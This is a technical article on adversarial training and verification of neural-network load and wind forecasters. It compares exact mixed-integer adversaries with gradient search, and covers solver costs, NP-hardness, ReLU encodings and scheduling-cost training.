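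Cevher's *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a simple example in which a gradient descent step increases the worst-case loss. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then the absolute value of θ. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step makes θ negative and raises the worst-case loss above zero.

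In that example, θ = 0 was already the best value, but the two-unit forecaster has a tie at weights that could still be improved. When w₂ = 1.5, the forecast is too low if x₁ is lost and too high if x₂ is lost, and the loss is 0.3025 in both cases.

- The gradient without x₁ is (0, −0.33). A step against it raises w₂, which pushes the forecast without x₂ even higher.
- The gradient without x₂ is (0.77, 0.11). A step against it lowers both weights, which pushes the forecast without x₁ even lower.

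Either step increases the worst-case loss. Lowering w₁ to 1.9 and raising w₂ to 1.55 would reduce it to about 0.29, but the software can only find such a step by using both gradients.

Exact ties are unlikely at arbitrary weights, but training tends to move towards them because the lowest point of a worst-case loss is often where two curves cross. If only w₂ could change, for example, its best value would be 1.5. Some ties are harmless because a recorded value equals its replacement, so two patterns produce the same input and the same gradient. In a batch of many examples, one misleading gradient has limited influence on the average.

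Evidence on the practical effect is mixed and comes from image recognition. Latorre and colleagues devised a step that follows the full theorem. It made classifiers with smooth units robust faster early in training. Ordinary adversarial training still did better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation (a common rescaling of each layer's inputs), and the researchers say current theory can't explain why.

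Missing the worst case can do as much damage as a tie. Suppose that, at the starting weights, the search returns the pattern without x₂, whose loss is 0.25, and overlooks the one without x₁. A step of size 0.5 then lowers w₁ to 1.65 and w₂ to 0.95, and the true worst-case loss rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Limits that are too tight can cause this error even with an exact solver, as the previous section showed for the same example. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that a substantially suboptimal inner solution can give a misleading update.

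This is the theoretical case for an exact adversary, but approximate ones often work well enough. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to an approximate search, but reports good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. Madry and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If an input is the worst within some smaller region, it is an exact solution for an adversary confined to that region, so a training step on that input should make progress against that weaker adversary.

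### Xu and Teng's load forecaster

Xu and Teng trained a load forecaster against an exact adversary, using the hourly load data and the 70-unit network described earlier. They dropped values more than three standard deviations from the mean, randomly assigned 80% of the examples to training and the rest to testing, and trained for 150 epochs. The adversary had a budget of six, so it could remove any combination of the weather measurements.

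Their training differs from the loop above in step 3. They do not choose between the lowest and highest forecasts but keep both, and they add the loss on complete data to preserve accuracy when nothing is missing:

total loss = L_clean + L_high + L_low.

Each term is an average squared error, and all three had equal weight. For the two-unit example at its starting weights, the total is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.75, whereas the worst-case loss alone is 0.49.

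Danskin's theorem applies to the highest and lowest forecasts separately, and the chain rule then gives the gradients of the squared errors. The tie at w₂ = 1.5 doesn't affect these gradients, because a single pattern gives the highest forecast and another gives the lowest. A gradient step on L_high and L_low alone would lower w₁ and raise w₂, which reduces both losses. But the forecast with complete data is 1.35, well above the target of 1, so adding the clean term makes the step lower w₂ instead, which raises the loss without x₁. The total loss is a compromise between the three terms, so reducing it does not always reduce the worst-case loss. It can even include the error from the least harmful pattern, because the highest forecast is the most accurate one when the true load is above every forecast the network can reach.

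Before any adversarial training, Xu and Teng used the same programs to attack an ordinary forecaster. Letting the attack remove more than three features made little difference. When the attack aimed to lower the forecast and the software replaced missing features with averages, the most harmful pattern usually removed three features, even though six were allowed. For a small share of examples, no pattern could lower the forecast. Removing features raised forecasts about as much as adding errors bounded by ε = 0.1 to the scaled features. When the aim was to lower forecasts, removing features consistently had more effect than these errors.

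Adversarial training made the forecasts steadier but less accurate on complete data. The table gives the average percentage error when nothing is missing.

| Training method | Error on training data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.81% | 6.07% |
| Adversarial, missing values replaced by zero | 6.83% | 6.95% |
| Adversarial, missing values replaced by the mean | 6.76% | 6.88% |

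On test data, the error rose by 0.88 and 0.81 percentage points, a relative increase of 14% and 13%. The operator gets these less accurate forecasts every hour, even if no measurement ever fails. However, the attacks generally moved the forecasts less than half as far as before. Training with zeros gave better protection, even when the software later inserted averages.

Xu and Teng also noticed that, with zero replacement, attacks that lower the forecast were much stronger than attacks that raise it, yet both had equal weight in the loss. They suggest giving more weight to L_high and less to L_low but report no test of this.

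A weakness of the robustness measure is that it doesn't involve the true load. It is the percentage by which an attack moves a model's forecast away from the same model's forecast on complete data, so a forecaster that ignored the weather would score a perfect zero. The modest rise in clean error suggests that the trained models still use the weather, but measuring the error against the true load under attack would have been a more direct test.

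The clean errors may also be slightly too low. Xu and Teng kept the weights from the epoch that did best on the test data, and a random split puts neighbouring hours into both the training and test sets. These choices affect all three models, so the differences between their errors are more reliable than the errors themselves.

The experiment compares adversarial training only with ordinary training. A forecaster trained with features removed at random, or with removals chosen by an approximate search, might have become just as steady. The results therefore support training on missing features, but they do not measure how much the exact solver contributed.

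### The time spent in the solver

Xu and Teng solved the programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Running the programs in parallel instead of one after another cut the average time per example from 49.73 to 3.16 milliseconds, a nearly 16-fold reduction. The total times for 32,000 examples and 150 epochs are as follows:

| Method | Per example | Per epoch | 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 49.73 ms | 26.5 minutes | 66 hours |
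| In parallel | 3.16 ms | 1.7 minutes | 4.2 hours |

Each example requires solving two programs, and Xu and Teng don't specify whether their times cover one or both. Their figures for an epoch, half an hour and 1.7 minutes, equal the time per example multiplied by 32,000. An epoch requires both programs, so the times most likely include both. If they cover only one, the totals double to about 133 and 8.4 hours. The totals could also be lower, because 32,000 is the size of the data set before the split. Counting only the 80% used for training reduces them to about 53 and 3.4 hours.

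Training time does not affect real-time use, because a finished forecaster needs only one run of the network per forecast. Xu and Teng call 1.7 minutes per epoch acceptable for a real-time application, but it is the developer who has to wait, and the wait recurs with each retraining. Comparing 20 settings of the learning rate or the loss weights, for example, would take about 84 hours in parallel.

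### Trying every pattern instead

Trying all 64 patterns of the six weather measurements is also exact. It takes about two million runs of the network per epoch, and each run takes 1,490 multiplications, for a total of about 3 billion. An ordinary processor can do billions of multiplications per second, so the search should take seconds, compared with 101 seconds for the solver running in parallel.

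Listing the patterns also works with any loss function and reveals ties, because the software computes the loss of every pattern. Xu and Teng could have trained the same forecaster without a mixed-integer program.

Listing the patterns becomes impractical as their number grows, and that number depends on both the budget and the number of features. Stratigakos and Andrianesis's wind forecaster has 24 measurements that can go missing, the latest three from each of eight plants, and they allow all 24 to be missing at once. The table assumes 32,000 examples throughout.

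| Features that can go missing | Budget | Patterns per example | Network runs per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 2 million |
| 24 | 3 | 2,325 | 74 million |
| 24 | 6 | 190,051 | 6.1 billion |
| 24 | 24 | 16.8 million | 537 billion |

With the same small network, if an epoch takes one second in the first case, it takes 36 seconds in the second, about 50 minutes in the third and about three days in the last. In the last case, 150 epochs would take more than a year. A graphics processor would shorten this considerably, but when the budget allows every feature to fail, each added feature doubles the work.

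Developers should therefore count the patterns that can occur before they use a solver. If a broken communication link always removes all three readings from a plant, eight plants give only 256 patterns, which are easy to list. When there are millions of patterns, the mixed-integer program has an advantage because each additional feature adds only one 0-1 variable. It may still be slow to solve, and Xu and Teng report no times for more than six features.

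With bounded errors, the possible inputs can't all be listed. Checking only the extreme values of each feature would be enough for a linear forecaster but not for a ReLU network, so an exact adversary needs the mixed-integer program. For instance, a wind turbine produces more power as the wind strengthens, until it shuts down to protect itself in a storm. If a forecaster has learned this, its highest forecast may occur at a wind speed in the middle of the uncertain range, which a check of the two ends would miss. Xu and Teng solved mixed-integer programs for bounded errors to attack a finished forecaster, but they didn't train against such errors or report how long the programs took. Their training times therefore come only from the case in which listing the patterns would have been enough.

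## Why the cost grows with the network and the data

The time needed to train a forecaster against an exact adversary is roughly

epochs × examples × programs per example × time per program.

Training Xu and Teng's load forecaster required solving about 150 × 32,000 × 2 = 9.6 million mixed-integer programs. The total solving time rises in direct proportion to each of these three numbers, and it can rise exponentially with the size of the network because each program takes longer to solve. Training took hours rather than years only because each program took milliseconds.

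### How many programs training needs

The number of epochs depends on how quickly the weights settle, and starting from a trained model can reduce it. In *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, Zhao and Kronqvist (2024) adjust image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way. Using the exact adversary only in the last 15 of 150 epochs would cut the number of mixed-integer programs by 90%, but the forecaster might end up less robust.

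The number of examples grows with the length and detail of the records. Four years of hourly data contain about 35,000 examples, and the same four years at 15-minute intervals contain about 140,000. A utility that trains a separate forecaster for each of 100 substations has to repeat the whole computation 100 times.

Two programs per example are enough when the forecaster predicts one number. A forecaster that predicts every hour of the next day has 24 outputs, so finding the lowest and highest forecast for each hour takes 48 programs per example. Their results do not give the worst total squared error over the day, because the input error that is worst for the morning may be harmless in the evening. Finding that total exactly requires maximising a sum of squares, as it does when one missing pattern applies to the whole data set.

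The time per program then decides whether training is feasible.

| Time per program | Total for 9.6 million programs, one after another |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 2.7 hours |
| 25 milliseconds | 2.8 days |
| 1 second | 111 days |
| 1 minute | 18 years |

Xu and Teng's programs took about 25 milliseconds each on average before they ran them in parallel. Parallel processors shorten the training time but don't reduce the total computation. If each program took one minute, a thousand processors would still need about a week for each training run.

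### What NP-hardness implies

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. One such question is whether any allowed input error can push a forecast above 60 GW. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, in this case by running the network once. But every known method for solving such problems takes time that, in the worst case, grows faster than any power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this.

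The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. The construction fits missing features closely. Let each feature be 1 when it is present and 0 when it is missing, and let any number be missing. The clause above becomes the hidden unit

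max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. If the forecast is the number of clauses minus the sum of these units, it equals the number of clauses that hold. The highest forecast therefore reaches the full number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that always found the worst missing pattern would solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and this is true even for networks with one hidden layer.

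With bounded errors, the inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which would satisfy every clause without solving the puzzle. Katz and colleagues add units that are meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. As printed, these units output 0 when the input is 0.5, and the accompanying constraint allows that output. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero fixes this, because for an input x between 0 and 1 the expression equals the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is zero only at those two values. The hardness result therefore holds for bounded errors too.

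The result concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't imply that any particular forecaster is slow to analyse. If six features can fail, 64 runs of the network are enough to find the worst case. If only one temperature is uncertain and the network has a single layer of 70 units, the forecast has at most 71 linear pieces, which are easy to check. Trained networks also differ from networks built to encode a puzzle. Katz and colleagues estimate that a solver may have to examine 2ⁿ cases for n units, but in their experiments it could ignore many units, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. They proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units.

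Because the problem is NP-hard, no substitute for the mixed-integer program can be fast on all ReLU networks and always find the worst case, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. A faster method may miss the worst case, give a bound that is too high, or work only on a restricted type of model.

### Unstable units and the size of the uncertainty set

Solution time depends less on the total number of hidden units than on the number of unstable ones, which need 0-1 variables. Tjeng and colleagues measured solution time and the number of unstable units for classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. They limited the solver to 20 minutes per image.

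| Training method | Hidden units | Unstable units, average | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Gradient search, same architecture | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Gradient search | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Semidefinite-programming bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two networks with 4,804 units have the same architecture, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The network with 500 units took longer than the one with 48,064. Part of that difference is specific to classification and doesn't apply to forecasters, which have no classes. The software can drop a digit from the search once it has proved that the digit can't get the highest score, and it could drop none for the 500-unit network.

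Few images needed much search when the limits on each unit were tight. For the fastest classifier in the table, the solver explored an average of 1.9 nodes, or subproblems, and more than half of the images needed none. The average rose to 650 nodes with limits that covered all possible images. It rose to about 1,280 when −M and M replaced each pair of limits, and the solver ran out of time on 3% of images. The tightness of the limits also explains the earlier differences in solution times for this classifier.

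The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 units, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of images. But that network had been trained to make its robustness easy to prove, and it misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images.

Enlarging ε makes more units unstable. In the two-unit temperature forecaster, a reading of 18 °C with ε = 0.5 leaves both units off, so the program needs no 0-1 variables. With ε = 1.5, the temperature can fall below 17 °C and the heating unit becomes unstable. With ε = 3, the cooling unit also becomes unstable. Filling in missing features with values far from typical ones has a similar effect, so replacing missing weather data with zero instead of the mean is likely to slow the solver.

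Training can offset the effect of a larger ε on the time needed to analyse a network. Tjeng and colleagues tested four networks of the same architecture, each trained for a different pixel change between 0.1 and 0.4 of the range. From the smallest change to the largest, the average times were 3.5, 7.3, 5.1 and 5.1 seconds, but the error on unaltered images rose from 1.9% to 26%.

It is unclear whether the programs become slower or faster to solve as a forecaster becomes more robust. Zhao and Kronqvist observe that adversarial examples are harder to find for more robust classifiers. This may not apply to forecasters, because a forecaster always has a worst case, while a robust classifier may have no adversarial example. If training makes the forecast less sensitive to the weather, fewer units may change state and the programs may get easier. Xu and Teng report only average times, which don't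 show whether the programs get slower or faster during training.

### Stronger encodings of a ReLU unit

The big-M encoding uses only a unit's total input a, not the separate inputs that add up to it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows how loose this can make the relaxation. Suppose a unit has 12 inputs between −1 and 1, and all its weights equal 1. If half of the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the total is 0 and so is the true output. But the limits on the total are −12 and 12, so the relaxation allows an output of up to 6, or up to 60 with 120 inputs. The tightest possible convex relaxation would allow only 0 in both cases.

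Their stronger encoding adds one inequality for every subset I of the unit's inputs. Let wᵢ be the weights, b the constant, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ the limits on input xᵢ. For positive weights, the inequality is

z ≤ Σ over i in I of wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − v)) + (b + Σ over i not in I of wᵢUᵢ)·v.

For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ are swapped. If I is empty, this becomes the big-M inequality z ≤ u·v, and if I contains every input, it becomes z ≤ a − l·(1 − v). Every other subset gives a new constraint.

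One of them is enough to correct the highest forecast in the worked example with two features. The relaxation gave 1.786 instead of 1.5 because it let the second unit output 0.386 when x₂ was missing, although the true output was 0.1. Taking I to contain only x₂ gives

h₂ ≤ s₂ + 0.1v₂.

When x₂ is missing, s₂ is 0, so h₂ can't exceed 0.1. The relaxed maximum falls to exactly 1.5 without any branching, and the relaxed minimum stays at 0.2.

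A unit with 40 inputs has about 1.1 trillion of these inequalities, too many to write down, so the software starts with big-M and adds only those that the current relaxed solution violates. Finding the most violated one takes a single pass over the inputs, because the software can check separately for each input whether including it in I lowers the limit.

Another encoding is equally tight for each unit but gives every unit its own copy of its inputs. It would need 1,562 continuous variables for Xu and Teng's network instead of 82, according to the formula in a shorter version of Anderson and colleagues' paper.

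Anderson and colleagues compared the encodings on 100 problems using a digit classifier with 692 hidden units. They allowed 30 minutes per problem and repeated the test on a network trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.

| Encoding | Average time, ordinary training | Average time, penalised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M with added inequalities | 174 s | 9 s |
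| Separate copies of inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |

With ordinary training, big-M ran out of time on 79 of the 100 problems, so its true average time is longer than the one in the table. The penalty helped the big-M methods by making 73% of units stable, compared with 28% without it. It did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images (98.0% with the penalty, 97.2% without), although the penalised network also trained for more epochs. A developer who plans to use an exact adversary can therefore gain a lot from suitable training, even before changing the encoding. In the shorter paper, Anderson and colleagues also tried a network with about 3,600 units, but they compared only the bounds and did not try to solve those problems to optimality.

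*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* describes a compromise between the big-M and full-strength encodings. The method divides each unit's inputs into a few groups and builds the tightest relaxation that uses only the group totals. One group is equivalent to big-M, and one group per input gives the full-strength encoding. Groups of inputs with similar weights worked better than random groups. The results below are for digit classifiers with two hidden layers. Each row covers 100 problems, with a limit of one hour per problem. The pixel change is the total over the whole image.

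| Hidden units | Total pixel change | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 solved, 58 s | 100 solved, 43 s | 100 solved, 84 s |
| 100 | 10 | 97 solved, 432 s | 98 solved, 270 s | 98 solved, 398 s |
| 200 | 2.5 | 92 solved, 525 s | 100 solved, 285 s | 94 solved, 554 s |
| 200 | 5 | 38 solved, 1,587 s | 59 solved, 588 s | 48 solved, 1,085 s |

The average times cover only the problems that all three encodings solved. Doubling the allowed change made big-M more than seven times slower on the smaller network. On the larger one, it cut the number of problems solved from 92 to 38.

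Using four groups was slower than big-M on the easiest problems, because tightening the relaxation also makes it larger. When training a small forecaster, each program already takes milliseconds, so the extra constraints may add more time than they save. They would be more useful for a network with hundreds of unstable units, but at 285 seconds per program, 9.6 million programs would take about 87 years on one machine. These times date from 2021 or earlier. Newer solvers and hardware should be faster, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster to make such training practical.

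### Verification tools in 2026

Much of the recent progress has come from tools that verify finished networks, which an annual competition compares on common problems. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams with thirteen tools took part in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

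The tool α,β-CROWN, which came first in 2026, uses branch and bound without solving a linear program at every node. It computes bounds by passing linear limits through the layers of the network, which a graphics processor can do quickly for many branches at once. It tightens these limits with gradient steps and splits the problem where they are still too loose.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming, passing its tight limits to a mixed-integer solver. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, also includes such a solver alongside its own branch-and-bound search, which runs on a graphics processor.

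Two of the benchmarks are close to forecasting. One contains convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor time series with 400 to 800 input values. Its robustness questions change 2 to 16 of these values by 5% to 40%. The other contains networks that predict how power stations should run to meet a given load, with 22 to 402 inputs. The time limits average about six minutes per question for the component networks and ten minutes for the power networks. These limits are not measured run times, but they indicate how long the organisers consider reasonable for one question about one trained network.

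The inner problem in training is to find the most harmful input. Verification only has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any allowed error can push the forecast above a threshold, so the search can stop as soon as the answer is certain. A developer could find the highest forecast with a series of these questions, each halving the range where it could lie. Seven questions narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width, so finding both the highest and lowest forecasts would take 14 questions per example.

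The competition also gives no bonus for speed within the time limit, and Ladner and colleagues subtract each tool's start-up time. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which tool would be fastest on millions of small problems.

Even for problems that verifiers handle well, checking every example in a training run would take far longer than checking a test set. Tjeng and colleagues needed about 10 hours on eight processors to check a full test set of 10,000 digits, roughly as long as training the network. Xu and Teng's training run presented 4.8 million examples, 480 times as many, so checking them at the same speed would take about 200 days.

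Verification requires the solver to prove its answer, but a gradient step in training uses only the pattern or perturbation that the solver found. Solvers often find the best solution early and spend the remaining time proving that nothing better exists, so a developer could stop each program after a fixed time and train on the best input so far. The adversary would then no longer be exact, and it would have to compete on speed with approximate searches that need less computation.

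### One program for a whole batch

When all examples share one missing pattern, a single program must cover the whole batch, so its size grows with the number of examples. For a network with 200 hidden units and a batch of 512 examples, that program needs up to 200 × 512 = 102,400 ReLU variables. With separate patterns, the same batch needs 1,024 programs with at most 200 ReLU variables each. If 73% of the units were stable, as in Anderson and colleagues' penalised network, about 27,500 variables would remain in the shared program.

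As with a single example, the number of missing patterns limits the search, but each relaxation now contains 512 networks and is slow to solve.

No such limit exists for a bounded error that all examples share, such as a miscalibrated thermometer that adds the same unknown amount to every reading. The copies interact only through that error, and each copy can have units that switch at different values of it. A fine scan of the possible errors is enough when only one thermometer is wrong, but when dozens of sensors are wrong at once, solving the batch exactly is infeasible for networks of this size.

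Solving for one pattern per batch also changes the problem. The worst pattern for one batch may differ from the worst for the next, so the average of the batch results is at least as high as the worst case for a single pattern across the data set.

### Forecasters without an exact linear encoding

The big-M approach works only for networks made of linear pieces. Tjeng and colleagues list the layers that qualify: fully connected and convolutional layers, average and maximum pooling, and ReLU units. Batch normalisation qualifies after training because it then applies a fixed linear formula. A convolutional forecaster that uses only these layers can therefore have an exact adversary.

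Two popular kinds of forecaster do not qualify:

- **LSTM networks** (long short-term memory) read a series one step at a time and carry a memory forward. They pass weighted sums through S-shaped curves, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, and multiply the results by the memory. Neither the curves nor the products are piecewise linear.
- **Attention**, the main component of transformers, decides how much weight each past reading should have. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, applies exponentials and a division, and multiplies again.

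A developer can replace each curve with a chain of straight segments and approximate the products in a similar way. The solver then finds the exact worst case for the approximation, not for the forecaster. Each approximated curve also needs extra 0-1 variables at every time step.

Time steps add to the computation even without curved activation functions. A simple recurrent network with ReLU units has an exact encoding, but the program needs a copy of every unit for every time step. Fifty units that read one week of hourly data need up to 8,400 variables for a single example.

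Some verification tools accept recurrent networks and transformers, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition. They enclose the curves between simpler bounds and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. The transformers in the competition are tiny. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. The benchmark's designers had made them smaller because transformers are difficult to verify. Each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range, and the networks classified about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A full-size attention forecaster is well beyond what these examples cover.

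### When the weights are also unknown

In the methods described so far, gradient descent chooses the weights and the solver only finds adversarial inputs. A more ambitious approach also treats the weights as variables, so that a single mixed-integer program finds the network with the lowest possible training loss.

The program then contains products of unknown weights and unknown unit outputs in every layer after the first, so it is no longer linear. Networks with one hidden layer are a special case, because researchers can rewrite their training as a convex problem without integer variables.

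Restricting the weights to 0 or 1 makes the products linear. Let w be such a weight, z a unit's output between 0 and u, and p the product of the two. Four inequalities define p exactly:

- p ≥ 0
- p ≤ u·w
- p ≤ z
- p ≥ z − u·(1 − w)

If w = 0, the first two inequalities force p to be 0. If w = 1, the last two force p to equal z. A weight of −1 or 1 needs only rescaling, since it equals 2w − 1. Three 0-1 variables can represent a weight that takes whole-number values from 0 to 7, but each such weight then needs three products.

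The program is still far larger than the inner problem. Xu and Teng's network has 1,010 weights after the first layer, and each needs a product for every example. With binary weights and 32,000 examples, the program has about 32 million products, in addition to 2.24 million ReLU variables.

The limits on each unit are also much looser, because they have to hold for every possible choice of weights. Suppose the 12 inputs lie between −1 and 1 and each weight is −1 or 1. The inputs to each unit then range from −12 to 12 in the first layer, −480 to 480 in the second and −9,600 to 9,600 in the third. Limits this wide make the relaxations very weak, so the solver can prune few branches early.

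Zhao and Kronqvist note that researchers have used mixed-integer programming to train networks, mainly simple ones, such as those with binary or integer weights. One method keeps the weights small for simplicity and the margin between classes large for robustness. A large margin makes a classifier harder to fool, but it doesn't protect the model against a specified uncertainty set.

Protecting against such a set makes the program even larger. With six features that can go missing, the weights have to work for all 64 patterns. Including every pattern for every example would require about 2 million copies of the network and 143 million ReLU variables. A developer could instead start with a few patterns, solve for the weights, find the worst pattern for those weights and add it to the program, but each round would require solving the whole training problem again.

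Bounded errors allow infinitely many inputs for each training point. Zhao and Kronqvist prove that, for a classifier, a finite number of adversarial examples can be enough. If the network classifies an example correctly by some minimum margin, it also classifies inputs in a neighbourhood of that example correctly, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods can cover the whole uncertainty set. But if each neighbourhood extended only ε/10 from its example in every feature, covering the set around a single training point with 12 features would take 10¹² examples.

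Zhao and Kronqvist consider the full problem intractable for networks of useful size; the largest they tested had more than 100,000 weights. Their method looks for a small change to the weights that corrects the network's output on a small set of known adversarial examples without making the loss on ordinary data much worse. It replaces the difficult constraints with a series of linear approximations. The adjusted networks withstood attacks better and lost little accuracy, but robustness was measured by how often an attack succeeded, because proving it would have been too hard.

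## Gradient search for bounded input errors

Most adversarial training finds perturbations without a solver, by increasing the loss step by step along its gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and it also gives the gradient with respect to the input features. Following the input gradient leads to a harmful perturbation within a few runs of the network. The method needs only gradients, so it also works for LSTM and attention forecasters, which have no exact linear encoding. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, a 2025 study of large pretrained forecasters, uses it as one of its attacks. However, the search can miss the worst case without any sign that it has.

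### Projected gradient ascent

When every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting δ within the limits.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move every feature by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Set any entry above ε back to ε and any entry below −ε back to −ε. This is the projection.
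5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points and keep the δ with the highest loss.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

δ ← clip( δ + η·sign(∇ (y − f(x + δ; θ))²), −ε, ε ),

where the gradient is taken with respect to δ. Most papers call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD, even when it climbs.

The step uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each feature separately, so even a feature with a small effect can move by the full ε. For a linear forecaster, a single step of size ε from the recorded input finds the exact worst case, unless the forecast there is exactly right, which makes the gradient zero. A ReLU network needs several smaller steps because its slope changes as the input moves. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), researchers first adapted such attacks from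 images to forecasting by replacing the classification loss with the squared error.

In the earlier temperature example, with a reading of 18 °C and ε = 3, the result depends on where the search starts. A third of the starting points lie below 17 °C and lead to the true worst case at 15 °C. A sixth lie above 20 °C and lead to the smaller peak at 21 °C. The remaining half lie on the flat stretch, where the search never moves. Three random starts have a 70% chance of finding the worst case, and ten have a 98% chance.

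Restarts help less when there are many features. Suppose a forecaster adds up twelve such temperature effects, each with its own thermometer. Only one start in 531,441 then leads all twelve readings to 15 °C. But on average, a search from a single start still achieves about 46% of the largest possible rise in the forecast, so it usually causes a large error even when it misses the worst case.

### The cost in forward and backward passes

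Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. Xu, Wang and Teng (2024), in *E2E-AT*, a study of load forecasting for power scheduling, therefore count

batches × (search steps + 1) × epochs

passes in each direction. With seven steps, adversarial training takes eight times as many passes as ordinary training.

For Xu and Teng's 70-unit network, a forward pass takes 1,490 multiplications and a backward pass roughly twice as many. A seven-step search therefore takes about 31,000 multiplications per example, or about 30 microseconds at a billion multiplications per second. Their mixed-integer programs took about 50 milliseconds per example when solved one after another, more than a thousand times as long. The comparison is rough because those programs were for missing features, and programs for bounded errors may take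 more or less time. The difference should widen for larger networks, since the time for a pass grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas solving time can grow exponentially.

Even the factor of eight can be avoided. Each backward pass in a search can also supply the gradient with respect to the weights, but the software normally discards it. "Free" adversarial training, a method from 2019, uses both gradients to update the perturbation and the weights in every pass. It repeats each batch for several passes, carrying the perturbation over from one to the next, and divides the number of epochs by the number of passes per batch, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. The disadvantage is that the weights change after every search step, so no search finishes against a fixed forecaster.

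### Lower bounds and wasted steps

Every perturbation the search tries is in the uncertainty set, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If that loss is low, either the forecaster is robust or the search got stuck, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

A stuck search can also waste a training step. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* notes that if the search returns an input that doesn't maximise the loss, the update direction for the weights may be zero, and training then can't proceed. This happens in the temperature example when the search stays at 18 °C. The forecast there is exactly right, so the weights don't change, although the worst-case loss is 16.

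Random starts limit the harm of missing the worst case, because each example is searched again from a new start in every epoch. If the chance of reaching 15 °C stayed at one in three, the search would reach it about 50 times in 150 epochs. This may be why gradient search works better for training, which only has to find the worst case often enough to correct the weights, than for certification, where missing it once gives the wrong answer.

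None of this restores the guarantee of Danskin's theorem, which requires a true maximiser. Xu and colleagues argue that an imperfect perturbation can still give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This is sometimes true, but not in the earlier example, where the search missed the loss of x₁.

### A load forecaster trained on scheduling costs

E2E-AT stands for end-to-end adversarial training. "End-to-end" means that the training loss is the cost of the decisions that follow from the forecast, not the forecast error. In the study, those decisions come from two optimisation problems:

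- **Dispatch** sets the generators' output at the lowest cost that meets the forecast load within the limits of the generators and transmission lines.
- **Redispatch** corrects the schedule once the actual load is known. It sheds load if generation is too low and stores the surplus if generation is too high.

Shedding costs far more than storage, and storage costs far more than generation. A forecast that is too low is therefore much more expensive than one that is too high by the same amount, but the squared error is the same for both.

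*Blending Data and Model for Robust and Secure Power System Operation*, a doctoral thesis (Xu, 2024), describes the forecaster, which predicts the load at 14 points of a small test grid from 88 inputs: six weather measurements for each point and four calendar values. It has hidden layers of 200, 200 and 100 ReLU units. The data come from a synthetic model of the Texas grid.

Training guards against two kinds of error. Weather inputs, scaled to between 0 and 1, may be off by up to ε. During redispatch, the susceptance of each transmission line, which determines how power divides among the lines, may also differ from its nominal value by a set percentage. The search takes seven steps of size 2ε/7, enough to cross the range from −ε to ε.

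Every forward pass must solve both scheduling problems, which together have more than 60 variables and 150 constraints. For 1,000 examples and 100 epochs, ordinary adversarial training would solve the pair about 800,000 times. The free method reduced the 100 epochs to 14 and solved the pair about 98,000 times. Training began from a forecaster trained in the ordinary way. Xu capped the size of the gradients because the cost can jump when a line or generator reaches its limit.

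The table gives scheduling costs on held-out data from the thesis's larger experiment, which used 8,760 hours of data. Input errors are at most 0.04 and line changes at most 10% in both the tests and the matching training runs. Each cost under attack is the highest found from three random starts.

| Trained against | Correct data | Input errors | Line changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 220 | 2,366 | 2,255 | 4,288 |
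| Input errors, using squared error | 462 | 1,300 | 2,647 | 3,415 |
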